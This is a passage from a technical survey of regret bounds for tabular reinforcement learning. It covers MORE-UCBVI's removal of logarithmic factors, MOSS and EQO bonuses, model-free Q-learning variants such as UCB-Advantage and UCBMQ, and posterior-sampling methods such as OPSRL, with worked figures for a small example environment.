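up to further logarithms, where L is the number of different collections of action sets that can occur. It holds even if an adversary chooses among them. In the yardstick environment, each of the 120 combinations of state and step can offer either action or both, so L is at most 3¹²⁰ and √(log L) at most about 11.5. If the action sets come from probability distributions fixed before learning starts, the proof needs to consider only the K collections that actually occur, so log K replaces log L.

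The problem is much harder if the agent doesn't learn which actions are available in a state until it reaches that state. For that version, Chen and Zhang cite an earlier lower bound of √(HK × 2^(A/2)), which grows exponentially with the number of actions.

The burn-in remains for stage-independent transitions. The agent pools its observations from all steps, so P̂ and Vₕ₊₁ share data even when the visit counts are fixed, and the card argument fails. In the yardstick environment, the original MVP's bound reaches the optimal rate at about S³A = 2,000 episodes, whereas √(H²SAK) falls below HK after only SA = 20 episodes. The algorithm by Du and colleagues, whose regret does not depend on the horizon, has a threshold of S¹⁵A⁵, or 32 quadrillion episodes. As of November 2026, Chen and colleagues list both this setting and infinite-horizon discounted problems as open.

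*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that some burn-in is unavoidable for agents that act forever without resets. For every algorithm, there is an environment with diameter at most D in which the expected regret is at least T/4 for all T up to DSA/32. The burn-in term in the paper's upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of S, ignoring logarithms. The authors conjecture that this factor can be removed, but they expect the proof to be very difficult and doubt that the technique for stage-dependent episodes would carry over.

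## Has the remaining logarithmic gap been closed?

The logarithmic gap has been closed for expected regret with stage-dependent transitions and enough episodes. In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues presented MORE-UCBVI, the first algorithm whose regret bound has a leading term of √(H³SAK) times a constant. The leading terms of earlier algorithms' bounds had the right powers of S, A, H and K but also contained logarithms, which the notation Õ hides. Azar and colleagues, for example, described UCBVI's bound as matching the lower bound "up to a logarithmic factor".

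The table shows selected algorithms from the comparison by Zamir and colleagues, with the extra factor calculated for the yardstick environment.

| Algorithm | Extra factor on √(H³SAK) | K = 1 million | K = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EULER (2019) | (log K)³ | 2,600 | 21,000 |
| MVP, modified (2023) | (log K)^(5/2) | 710 | 4,000 |
| UCBVI (2017) and MVP, original (2020) | log K | 14 | 28 |
| EQO (2025) | √(log(HSA) × log K) | 8.7 | 12 |
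| MORE-UCBVI (2026) | none | 1 | 1 |

Several of these algorithms assume stage-independent transitions, so Zamir and colleagues convert these algorithms' bounds to the stage-dependent case by including the step number in the state. The factors in the bounds come from proofs and do not predict which algorithm will have lower regret in practice.

### Why a bonus that never fails costs a logarithm

A variance-based bonus has the form √(σ²ℓ/n), where σ² is the variance of the next state's value, n is the number of times the action has been tried and ℓ is a logarithmic factor. Strict optimism requires the bonus to exceed the estimation error at every visit in every episode. Since n can take up to K different values over K episodes, a union bound allows a failure probability of about δ/K for each value, so ℓ is about log(K/δ). With δ = 1/K, the usual choice for a bound on expected regret, ℓ is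 about 28 for a million episodes and √ℓ is about 5.3.

Since ℓ is the same at every visit, it comes out of the sum of bonuses along the agent's path:

Σ √(σ²ℓ/n) = √ℓ × Σ √(σ²/n), which is of order √ℓ × √(H³SAK).

The proof for UCBVI picks up a second factor of √(log K) from the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is why its factor in the table is log K. More careful addition avoids this second factor but can't remove √ℓ, which is part of the bonus itself. Zamir and colleagues argue that the regret of such algorithms actually contains the extra logarithm, and cite a 2021 result by Kalvit and Zeevi that proves this for the corresponding bandit algorithm.

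With the fixed logarithm, protection against error is as strict on the 100,000th try as on the tenth. Late errors are much smaller, so an agent can tolerate them more often.

### A logarithm that shrinks with experience

In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, used this to remove the logarithm for bandits. Their algorithm MOSS (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case) pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and bonus. With A arms and K rounds, the bonus of an arm after n pulls is

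√(max{log(K/(An)), 0}/n).

It disappears once the arm has had an equal share of the rounds, K/A. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that happens after 5,000 pulls:

| Pulls n | Bonus with a fixed logarithm, √(log K/n) | MOSS bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 0.043 | 0 |

Over an arm's first N = K/A pulls, the MOSS bonuses add up to at most √(2πN), or about 2.5√N, for any number of rounds K. With the fixed logarithm, the sum is about 6.1√N when K is 10,000 and 7.4√N when K is a million.

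The smaller bonus no longer guarantees optimism. If the best arm returns unusually low rewards, its score can fall below its true average, and the gambler may switch to a worse arm. The chance that the score ever falls below that average by Δ or more is about A/(KΔ²), ignoring constants. In the example, that is 2% for a shortfall of 0.1. Averaged over all possible shortfalls, the loss is about 2√(A/K) per round, or 2√(AK) in total, so these failures don't raise regret above the optimal rate.

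Audibert and Bubeck prove that the regret of MOSS is at most 49√(AK) and report that careful tuning lowers the constant to 5.7. For the two arms, the tuned bound is about 810, compared with about 960 from their bound for UCB1, the standard optimistic algorithm. But on easier problems, where the gaps between arms stay fixed as the run gets longer, the bound for MOSS has an extra factor of A, and Audibert and Bubeck expect UCB1 to do better.

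### Estimates that are almost optimistic

Extending this to MDPs is harder because an underestimate at one step lowers the estimates at all earlier steps. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) showed that an agent can tolerate such underestimates if their total stays small. Its algorithm, EQO (Exploration via Quasi-Optimism), plans like UCBVI but uses a bonus of c/n, where c is the same for all states and actions. EQO doesn't need to estimate variances.

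The idea is to split the usual error bound in two. For any λ between 0 and 1,

√(σ²ℓ/n) ≤ λσ²/(4H) + Hℓ/(λn),

because the geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. EQO's bonus covers only the last term. The remaining λσ²/(4H) can make the agent's estimate too low at every step, but by the law of total variance the σ² along an episode add up to at most order H². The accumulated shortfall is therefore of order λH. Lee and Oh prove that the agent's estimates are never more than (3/2)λH below the true optimal values, with high probability. They call this property quasi-optimism.

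A small λ means large bonuses and a lot of exploration, while a large λ means estimates that may be far too low. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, regret is at most of order

HKλ + HSA/λ.

The two terms are equal at λ = √(SA/K), where each is H√(SAK), the optimal rate for stage-independent transitions.

In the yardstick environment with a million episodes and δ = 1/100, Lee and Oh's formula gives c ≈ 3,750. After 1,000 tries the bonus is 3.75, while UCBVI's simple bonus is still 68. The permitted shortfall is about 5.3 out of 12, so the guarantee of quasi-optimism is weak at a million episodes. With 100 million episodes, the shortfall is about 0.6. EQO's regret bound, with all constants included, falls below the trivial limit HK after about 33 million episodes, compared with 240 million for the refined analysis of UCBVI's simple bonus. EQO also assumes less about the environment, because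 its proof requires only the optimal values to be at most H and allows the total reward of a single episode to exceed H.

Two logarithms remain in EQO's leading term. One is log(HSA/δ), which comes from requiring the error bounds to hold for all states, actions and steps at once. The other is roughly log K and comes from summing the 1/n bonuses.

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the logarithm that usually appears when a high-probability bound is converted to one on expected regret. Their bounds hold for every failure probability δ at once with the same algorithm settings, so the user no longer has to set δ = 1/K. If regret is at most a + b log(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ for every δ, then expected regret is at most a + b, because log(1/δ) averages to 1 over δ between 0 and 1.

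For bandits, this is enough to remove every logarithm in A and K. With a bonus of c/n, where c = σ√(K/A) and σ measures the noise in the rewards, the regret is at most

σ√(AK) × (log(4/δ) + 3/2), plus the sum of the gaps between the arms.

For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, this limits expected regret to about 275. In MDPs, the factor √(log(HSA) × log K) from the table remains.

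### The bonus of MORE-UCBVI

MORE-UCBVI (Minimax Optimal Regret in Expectation with UCBVI) combines a MOSS-style logarithm with variance-based bonuses. It keeps UCBVI's backward induction, with separate counts for each step, and changes only the bonus, which is the larger of

b₁ = √(64Ṽ/n × log(B/(nṼ))) and b₂ = 4096H²SL/n.

Here B = HK/(SA), L = log(10HS²AK⁴), and the logarithm in b₁ is replaced by 1 whenever it is less than 1. Ṽ is a conservative estimate of the variance, equal to twice the variance under the observed frequencies (or 2, if that variance is below 1) plus 64H²SL/n.

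B works like an exploration budget. The logarithm in b₁ shrinks as n grows and reaches its minimum of 1 when n is about B divided by the variance. Actions with very uncertain outcomes use up their budget in fewer tries. For a variance of q, the b₁ bonuses over N tries add up, apart from constant factors and smaller terms, to at most

6√B + qN/√B.

In the first part, before n reaches B/q, the bonus is larger by a factor of √q, but the number of tries is smaller by a factor of q, so q cancels from the sum. Once n reaches B/q, the logarithm is 1 and each bonus is at most q/√B.

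If b₁ had log(B/n) instead, the early tries would contribute √(qB). Since q can be of order H², the same calculation would give √(H⁵SAK), which is too large by a factor of H.

### How far an underestimate can spread

As with MOSS, the smaller bonus sometimes leaves the agent's estimates below the true values. The original MVP proof therefore no longer applies. It uses optimism at step h + 1 to prove optimism at step h, but now the estimates at step h + 1 may be too low in some states and too high in others.

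Zamir and colleagues therefore prove a stability lemma. Let V be the agent's estimates for the next states and V′ any other values between 0 and H, such as the true optimal ones. For any distribution p over next states, and with b(V) denoting the bonus calculated from V,

pV + b(V) ≥ pV′ + b(V′) − (1 + 1/(16H)) × p(V′ − V)₊.

The subscript + means that only states where V is lower than V′ count. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Their true values are 5 and 0, and the agent's estimates are 4.8 and 1. The average shortfall is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, since the overestimate for the second state is not counted. By the lemma, with H = 12, the agent's value for the action is at most 0.1005 lower than if it had used the true values.

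The lemma holds because the bonus changes little when the value estimates change. A change in V affects the variance in b₁, but b₂ does not depend on V and keeps the total bonus large enough to dampen the effect. The constant in b₂ is as large as 64 × 64 = 4096 because the proof needs it to be at least 64 times the constant in b₁.

Let dₕ(s) be the amount by which the agent underestimates the optimal value of state s at step h. The proof uses half of the bonus to replace the observed frequencies P̂ with the true probabilities P. With the other half it obtains

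dₕ(s) ≤ [(P − P̂)V⋆ₕ₊₁ − ½ × bonus]₊ + (1 + 1/(4H)) × Pdₕ₊₁,

where P, P̂ and the bonus belong to the optimal action in s, and the bonus is calculated from V⋆. The first term is a new error at this step. The second passes on errors from the next step, and over 12 steps they grow by a factor of at most 1.28.

Applying this inequality repeatedly, from the last step back to the first, gives a sum of new errors, each weighted by the probability that the optimal policy reaches the state where the error occurs. These probabilities come from the true environment, so they don't depend on the agent's data. It is therefore enough to bound each new error on average, without a union bound over all states, which would bring back a logarithm.

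To limit the average error, Zamir and colleagues adapt Bernstein's inequality to a logarithm that shrinks with n. For observations with variance σ² and range c, the probability that the average plus the bonus is ever more than Δ below the true mean is at most

16δ × (σ²/Δ² + c/Δ).

This covers all sample sizes simultaneously without an extra factor for the number of sizes. In small samples, the logarithm is still large and failures are rare. In samples much larger than σ²/Δ², the average is unlikely to be off by Δ even without a bonus. With δ chosen according to B, the expected new error for an action is of order σ²/√B, with variances below 1 treated as 1.

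### Balancing the two costs

The total regret is at most the cost of underestimates plus the cost of overestimates. Along an episode, the variances add up to order H², so underestimates cost about H²/√B per episode and H²K/√B over the run. The main cost of overestimates is the sum of the bonuses, which over all HSA combinations of step, state and action is about

HSA√B + H²K/√B.

Increasing the budget B raises the regret term from the bonuses and lowers the one from the underestimates. The two terms are equal at B = HK/(SA), where each is √(H³SAK). For a million episodes in the yardstick environment, this gives B = 600,000 and about 186,000 for each term. Quadrupling B would double the bonus term to 372,000 and halve the underestimate term to 93,000.

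Even with the bonuses under control, a logarithm could return through the agent's overestimates of some actions, which arise because those actions' outcomes were better than average. A bound on this error that holds at every visit introduces at least a factor that grows with log log K. Zamir and colleagues instead bound the expected sum of the errors, which is of order σ√N, where N is the expected number of visits.

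They credit two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra, with helping to remove two logarithmic factors. Putting the variance inside the logarithm of b₁ removed a factor of log H, and the stability lemma removed a factor of log S. They state in their acknowledgement that they formulated the problem and developed most of the proof ideas themselves.

### What the theorem guarantees

The resulting theorem is

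E[Regret(K)] ≤ O(√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)²).

The second term is large in runs of moderate length. In the yardstick environment, it is 345,600(log K)². Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when K = 3,456,000 × (log K)⁴, which is about 2.3 trillion episodes.

| Episodes K | Largest possible regret HK | √(H³SAK) | H³S²A(log K)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 million | 186,000 | 66 million |
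| 1 billion | 12 billion | 5.9 million | 148 million |
| 2.3 trillion | 28 trillion | 282 million | 280 million |
| 1 quadrillion | 12 quadrillion | 5.9 billion | 412 million |

The sum of the two terms falls below HK after about 7 million episodes. The bound for the modified MVP of Zhang and colleagues, which has no burn-in but a factor of (log K)^(5/2), falls below HK after about 890 million. At this size, the powers of log K delay a useful guarantee longer than the burn-in does.

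However, the constants in MORE-UCBVI's bonus are very large. In the yardstick environment, b₂ is about 5.9 million × L/n, and no value estimate can fall below its cap until some bonus is below 1, which takes at least 530 million episodes. In any shorter run, all actions have the same estimated value, so the agent chooses between them arbitrarily. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect that they could be much smaller.

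The guarantee also covers only expected regret. For bandits, Lee and Oh's 2026 bound covers the whole distribution of regret without a logarithm in A or K, but nobody has proved such a bound for MDPs.

### Finding a good policy

Zamir and colleagues also use MORE-UCBVI for best-policy identification. To find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ, they run the algorithm several times from scratch and pick one policy at random from each run. Each run is long enough that its policy is within ε/3 of the optimum with probability at least 1/2. For δ = 1/100 they need eight runs, and the probability that none of the eight policies is within ε/3 of the optimum is at most 1/256. They then play each policy repeatedly to estimate its value and return the one with the highest estimate.

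The total number of episodes is at most of order

H³SA log(2/δ)/ε² + H²(log(2/δ))²/ε² + H³S³A(log(eHSA))⁴ log(2/δ).

If ε is at most 1/(S(log(eHSA))²) and δ is not exponentially small in HSA, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues up to a constant. No earlier algorithm had achieved this. In the yardstick environment, where values go up to 12, ε must be at most about 0.0024.

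The last term does not shrink as the allowed error grows, so it dominates when that error is large. The modified MVP can then need fewer episodes. The table leaves out constants, the shared factor log(2/δ) and the episodes used to test the policies.

| Permitted shortfall ε | MORE-UCBVI | Modified MVP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 billion | 400 million |
| 0.1 | 6.1 billion | 180 billion |

### What remains open

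The modified MVP avoids the burn-in and MORE-UCBVI avoids the logarithms in the leading term, but no known algorithm does both.

Zamir and colleagues also leave open the case of stage-independent transitions. MORE-UCBVI works in such environments, but it keeps separate counts for each step, so its bound is too large by a factor of √H. The horizon-free algorithm by Du and colleagues has the right leading rate only up to powers of log(SAK/δ). The upper and lower bounds for stage-independent transitions therefore still differ by logarithmic factors, even for very large K.

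## Can simpler or randomised algorithms match the lower bound?

UCBVI, MVP and MORE-UCBVI store an estimate of every transition probability and add exploration bonuses when they plan. Model-free and randomised algorithms can also reach the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. Model-free algorithms store only value estimates, but those that save memory need a very long burn-in before they do so. Randomised algorithms plan with randomly drawn environments or values, and the versions with a proven optimal rate add a good deal of optimism to the draws.

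### Learning without a transition model

With stage-dependent transitions, a model consists of one probability for each combination of step, state, action and next state, or HS²A numbers in total. Q-learning stores one value for each combination of step, state and action, or HSA numbers. In the yardstick environment that is 240 numbers instead of 2,400, and with 1,000 states it would be 24,000 instead of 24 million. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* counts an algorithm as model-free if its memory grows more slowly than HS²A. Q-learning also needs less computation, because it updates a single value after each step, whereas UCBVI goes through all HS²A probabilities before every episode.

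An early model-free algorithm with a guarantee was delayed Q-learning, which Strehl and colleagues introduced in 2006. It waits until it has tried an action many times and then replaces the old value with the average of the recent results. Jin and colleagues calculate that its guarantee implies a regret of order T^(4/5). For 12 million steps that is about 460,000, while √T is about 3,500. In 2018 they achieved √T growth by adding a bonus to ordinary Q-learning:

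```
Input: S, A, H, K, failure probability δ, constant c
L ← log(SAHK/δ)
n_h(s,a) ← 0,  Q_h(s,a) ← H,  V_h(s) ← H for all s, a, h
V_{H+1}(s) ← 0 for all s

For each episode k = 1, ..., K:
    For h = 1, ..., H:
        In state s, take the action a with the largest Q_h(s,a)
        Observe the reward r and the next state s′
        n_h(s,a) ← n_h(s,a) + 1,  t ← n_h(s,a)
        α ← (H+1)/(H+t),  bonus ← c√(H³L/t)
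        Q_h(s,a) ← (1−α) Q_h(s,a) + α [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + bonus ]
        V_h(s) ← min{ H, max_a Q_h(s,a) }
```

The expression in square brackets is the target. It contains the value of the next state that occurred. Repeated updates average over the possible next states, so the agent never needs to know their probabilities.

Q-learning also has a statistical advantage. As Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021) point out in *UCB Momentum Q-learning*, it avoids the shared data behind the S² in UCBVI's bound. The agent has its estimate Vₕ₊₁ before it observes s′, so the estimate cannot depend on which s′ is drawn.

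### Why the step size matters

The step size α determines how quickly old targets lose weight in the value estimate. With α = 1/t, the estimate is the plain average of all targets so far. This would be ideal if the targets differed only by chance, but the early ones are computed from early value estimates, which start at H and are far too high.

Suppose an action always leads to the same state. The agent's estimate for that state is 12 during the first 100 tries and then falls to the correct value of 2. After 200 tries, the plain average of these estimates is 7, which is 5 too high, and after 1,000 tries it is still 1 too high. With the step size α = (H+1)/(H+t) and H = 12, the error after 200 tries is about 0.002.

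This step size gives the i-th of t targets a weight of roughly (H+1)/t × (i/t)^H. For H = 12, the most recent twelfth of the targets gets about 68% of the total weight, and the first half gets about 0.01%.

The regret proof has to limit how much one overestimate at step h + 1 adds to all later estimates at step h. With the step size (H+1)/(H+t), the weights of a single target, summed over all later updates, add up to exactly 1 + 1/H. The error therefore grows by a factor of less than e over H steps, as in the proof for UCBVI. With 1/t, the first target has a weight of 1/t after t updates, and over a million updates these weights add up to about 14. In the same argument, the bound on the error would then grow 14-fold at each step, or by a factor of about 10¹⁴ over 12 steps. Ménard and colleagues note that it is unclear how to prove any bound for this step size that is not exponential in H.

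Forgetting old targets faster doesn't solve the problem either. A step size of 1/√t would base the estimate on roughly the last √t targets, or 1,000 out of a million, which would make it much noisier.

### The factor that forgetting costs

Only about the last n/H of n targets count, so the error in the estimated mean is of order H/√(n/H) = √(H³/n), compared with H/√n for an average over all n. This is why the algorithm's bonus contains H³. Adding up the bonuses gives a regret of order √(H⁵SAK), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H.

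Jin and colleagues also analyse a variance-based bonus, which the agent can compute by storing only a few numbers per Q-value. It lowers the leading term to √(H⁴SAK), but adds a term of √(H⁹S³A³). In the yardstick environment, this changes the bound from 2,231√K to 644√K + 6.4 million, so the variance-based bonus has the better guarantee only after about 16 million episodes. Jin and colleagues do not know whether the extra term is necessary or comes from their proof.

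This leaves a gap of √H to the lower bound. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, trace it to the discarded data and close it with an algorithm called UCB-Advantage. They split the value estimate into two parts,

V = Vref + (V − Vref),

where Vref is a reference value that the agent eventually stops changing. The agent can average Vref over every next state it has ever observed, because a fixed reference does not go out of date. It has to estimate the correction V − Vref from recent data, but the correction is small, so chance distorts it little. Any fixed reference would give the right average, since it enters once with a plus and once with a minus. A poor one only makes the correction larger and noisier.

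Suppose an action in the yardstick environment leads with equal probability to states with values 12 and 0, and the agent has tried it 12,000 times. Ordinary optimistic Q-learning effectively uses the last 1,000 tries, which gives a standard error of 6/√1,000 ≈ 0.19. With a reference value, the standard error of the main part of the estimate is 6/√12,000 ≈ 0.055. UCB-Advantage is designed to learn a reference within 1/√H ≈ 0.29 of the optimal value, so the correction adds at most about 0.005.

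UCB-Advantage replaces the step size with stages. For each combination of state, action and step, the agent groups its tries into stages. The first stage has H tries, and stage lengths then grow by a factor of 1 + 1/H. The agent updates the Q-value only at the end of a stage and estimates the correction from that stage alone. This has much the same effect as the step size of Jin and colleagues, but the agent changes its policy far less often.

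### Settling the reference early

The agent has to learn the reference values first. UCB-Advantage fixes the reference for a state only after about SAH⁶ visits at the given step, which is 60 million in the yardstick environment before constants and logarithms. The full regret bound is

√(H³SAK) + S²A^(3/2)H^(33/4)K^(1/4), up to logarithms.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, put the resulting burn-in at S⁶A⁴H²⁸ steps, or S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes. That is about 2 × 10³⁶ episodes in the yardstick environment, which has 1.3 × 10³⁶ deterministic policies. An agent could therefore play each policy once before this guarantee reached the optimal rate.

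Q-EarlySettled-Advantage keeps a pessimistic value estimate alongside the optimistic one, computing it by Q-learning with the bonus subtracted. The true optimal value lies between the two. Once they differ by at most 1 in a state, the agent permanently fixes the reference for that state. The reference is then at most 1 too high. This is less accurate than in UCB-Advantage but accurate enough, because corrections never exceed 2, whereas values can be as large as H. The smaller range offsets the loss from using only 1/H of the data.

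The regret bound becomes √(H³SAK) + H⁶SA, with memory still of order HSA, and the burn-in falls to SAH⁹ episodes. For the yardstick environment this is 103 billion, which is far less than 2 × 10³⁶ but far more than UCBVI's 3.5 million. The saving is in the number of states. At a horizon of 12, the new burn-in is shorter than UCBVI's only if the environment has more than H³ = 1,728 states. (Li and colleagues attribute a longer burn-in to UCBVI, and with their figure the crossover comes at 144 states.)

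### Correcting old targets instead of forgetting them

UCB Momentum Q-learning (UCBMQ), the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, keeps all the old targets and corrects them. For every state, action and step it stores a function W, which is an average of the past value estimates for the possible next states. After the n-th try, it updates

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α[r + V(s′)] + γ[V(s′) − W(s′)],

with α about 1/n and γ about H/n, and adds the exploration bonus separately. The last term is the momentum. If the agent's value estimates have fallen since the early tries, V(s′) is below W(s′), and the momentum pulls Q down.

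The update therefore has two speeds. The slow one averages out the chance in which next state occurs, using all n tries. The fast one follows changes in the value estimates, as quickly as the step size H/n would. The fast part adds some noise of its own, but V − W shrinks as the estimates settle, so this noise affects only the smaller term of the regret bound:

√(H³SAK) + H⁴SA.

The burn-in is SAH⁵ episodes, or about 5 million in the yardstick environment, and it grows only linearly with the number of states. But W has one entry for each possible next state, so UCBMQ stores HS²A numbers, as many as a transition model. As Li and colleagues point out, it is not model-free by the definition of Jin and colleagues, though Zamir and colleagues call it model-free and say it uses less memory.

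As of November 2026, Chen and colleagues still list as an open question whether a model-free method can be optimal for all sample sizes without giving up its memory advantage. Model-based methods have been optimal over a wider range of sample sizes since the modified MVP, which needs no burn-in with stage-dependent transitions.

### Acting on a random draw

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) stores a model but adds no bonuses. Thompson proposed the underlying method for bandits in 1933, and Osband and colleagues extended it to MDPs in 2013. The agent represents its uncertainty about each set of transition probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, with one parameter for each possible next state. A next state's average probability is its parameter's share of the total, and the sampled probabilities vary less when the total is larger.

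```
Set all Dirichlet parameters to their prior values, for example 1

For each episode k = 1, ..., K:
    For every s, a, h: draw one vector of transition probabilities
        from the Dirichlet distribution for (s,a,h)
    Compute the optimal policy for these probabilities
        by backward induction
    Play this policy for the whole episode
    After each transition from (s,a,h) to s′:
        add 1 to the parameter for s′ in that distribution
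```

Where the agent has little data, the draws vary widely, and some make an untested action look good enough to try. Because the agent follows one draw for a whole episode, it can carry out a multi-step plan to reach an unfamiliar state.

In the Low/High environment, suppose the agent knows everything except the chance p that a climb succeeds, and starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. Climbing at step 1 is worthwhile if p is above 0.125. After one failed climb, a value of p drawn from the posterior exceeds this threshold with probability 0.875² ≈ 77%, and after ten failures in a row with probability 0.875¹¹ ≈ 23%.

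### Why a good average proves little about the worst case

The standard analysis of PSRL assumes that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. Given the data so far, the true environment and the one the agent draws have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the value of the agent's policy in the drawn environment and its value in the true one. UCBVI's proof uses optimism to reach a similar expression, and the rest of the argument is much the same.

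For one fixed environment, the two optimal values need not be equal, and the draws can be too pessimistic for a very long time. If the agent in the Low/High environment starts with Dirichlet parameters of 1 for success and 99 for failure, it expects climbs to succeed 1% of the time. A draw then exceeds 0.125 with probability 0.875⁹⁹, or about once in 550,000 episodes. Until that happens, the agent waits and learns nothing about climbing. It loses 0.7 per episode, which adds up to about 386,000. Its Bayesian regret can still be small, because a success rate as high as ½ is extremely unlikely under this prior. Any particular environment has probability zero under a Dirichlet prior, so a bound on the average regret over environments does not limit the regret in that one.

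A worst-case proof needs another source of optimism. It is enough for each draw to reach the true optimal value with some fixed probability q. The true value can then exceed the average draw by at most 1/q times the draws' average upward deviation. If the draws are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and q is 16%, this limit is about 2.5σ. The difficulty is proving that the draws spread far enough to reach the true value with probability q.

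### Optimistic posterior sampling

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, gave an early worst-case analysis for agents that act without resets in an environment of diameter D. Their algorithm widens the posterior by dividing all counts by a logarithmic factor. For each state and action, it then takes on the order of S log(SA/δ) draws and uses the most favourable one. If it has tried an action too rarely, then instead of sampling from the posterior it lowers each observed frequency by a margin of error and moves the freed probability to a randomly chosen state.

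They claimed a regret bound of order D√(SAT) for long runs, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S. They later acknowledged a mistake in the proof, and the corrected bound is DS√(AT), the same as for UCRL2. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) examines the lemma that failed. The lemma was meant to limit the largest error that the observed frequencies can cause for any value function, including one picked after seeing the data, without a factor that grows with S. But this error can grow like √S, as it can with UCRL2's plausible sets.

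Agrawal and Jia had also asked whether fewer draws would do and whether the dependence on S could be improved. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, answered yes to both for episodic problems. Their algorithm, OPSRL, works like PSRL with three changes:

- It divides the counts by a factor κ, which widens the posterior by about √κ.
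- It takes J draws for each state, action and step, and during backward induction uses the draw with the highest expected next value.
- Its prior consists of n₀ fictitious transitions to an imaginary state that pays a reward of 2 at every step, more than any real state can.

Earlier work had broken the Dirichlet distribution down into simpler distributions of single probabilities, which lost a factor that grows with S. Tiapkin and colleagues instead compare the expected next value under a random draw directly with a normal distribution. Their choice of J corresponds to a chance of at least 8% that a single draw is optimistic enough. A number of draws that grows only logarithmically then makes it very unlikely that all of them fall short. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

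√(H³SAK × L³) + H³S²A × L³, where L is of order log(HSAK/δ).

OPSRL's regret bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with the same burn-in as UCBVI. OPSRL also needs as much memory as UCBVI. A variant that replans only at the states it visits reduces the computation per episode from order HS²A to order HSA.

For a million episodes in the yardstick environment and δ = 1/100, the formulas give κ ≈ 118 and J = 298. The prior contains at least 27,000 fictitious transitions for each action, so the imaginary state outweighs the real data for a long time. Agrawal and Jia's formula gives only about 76 draws, ignoring constants, so the logarithmic number of draws is smaller only in larger environments. With 1,000 states, J is 354, while Agrawal and Jia's formula gives about 12,200.

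Later work has applied posterior sampling to related problems. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) extends OPSRL to stochastic shortest path problems, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) uses posterior sampling in a model-free algorithm. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) uses it to find the best policy. The agent computes the policy that looks best so far, then draws environments until it finds one in which a different policy is optimal. It explores to distinguish that environment from its current estimate. As the permitted error probability goes to zero, the number of episodes approaches the minimum for the actual environment.

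### Random values instead of random environments

An agent can also randomise its values directly. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) adds normally distributed noise to the rewards before each episode, plans with its estimated transition probabilities and acts greedily on the resulting values. The noise replaces the bonus, and if it is about as large as the bonus would be, the values are optimistic with a fixed probability.

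Russo proved the first worst-case regret bound for RLSVI in 2019. It grows like S^(3/2), a factor of S more than the lower bound. Pacchiano and colleagues later reduced the excess to √S with a variant that resamples past rewards instead of adding normal noise. Xiong and colleagues then scaled the noise to the estimated variance of the next state's value, as UCBVI-BF does with its bonus, and obtained the optimal √(H³SAK) up to logarithms. Randomised value functions also work outside the tabular setting, and Tiapkin and colleagues note that researchers have used them successfully in deep reinforcement learning.

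### Does sampling beat optimism?

Osband and Van Roy argue that posterior sampling (PSRL) outperforms optimistic algorithms for a statistical and a computational reason. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 assumes the best plausible case for every state and action at once. Suppose an episode passes through 12 states, and each adds an independent error of about 0.1 to the estimated total reward. The best cases add up to 1.2, but errors in both directions partly cancel, so the typical total error is only √12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35. A posterior draw differs from the estimate by about this smaller amount. An optimistic agent could match this by using a joint set of plausible environments, but finding the best environment in such a set is generally intractable. PSRL only has to solve one ordinary environment per episode.

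Their evidence is a set of simulations, in which PSRL had much lower regret than algorithms like UCRL2, and a Bayesian regret bound without the extra √S. Tiapkin and colleagues also say PSRL performs competitively with bonus-based algorithms, despite its weaker guarantees.

Later results weaken the argument for sampling on worst-case rates. UCRL2 was a weak baseline because its regret bound has an extra factor of √S. The variance-based version of UCBVI matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so sampling cannot improve on its rate. In the hard environment used to prove that bound, only one transition per episode is uncertain, so there are no errors across steps that could cancel. Sampling may still have an advantage in environments where many uncertain steps matter.

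The simulations also support a different algorithm from the one with the guarantee. Tiapkin and colleagues left open whether plain PSRL, which uses a single draw from the ordinary posterior, has a comparable worst-case bound. In the yardstick example, OPSRL takes the best of 298 draws from a posterior about 11 times wider. Once the real data outweigh the prior, this raises the expected next value by roughly 30 ordinary posterior standard deviations, compared with about 14 for the main term of UCBVI-BF's bonus.

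The regret bounds in the table omit logarithmic factors. According to Zamir and colleagues, the leading terms for UCBMQ, OPSRL and the algorithm by Xiong and colleagues include a factor of (log K)^(3/2), which is about 51 for a million episodes. The corresponding factor for UCB-Advantage in the yardstick environment is about 15.

| Algorithm | Worst-case regret | Memory | Optimal rate from K = | For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 |
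|---|---|---|---|---|
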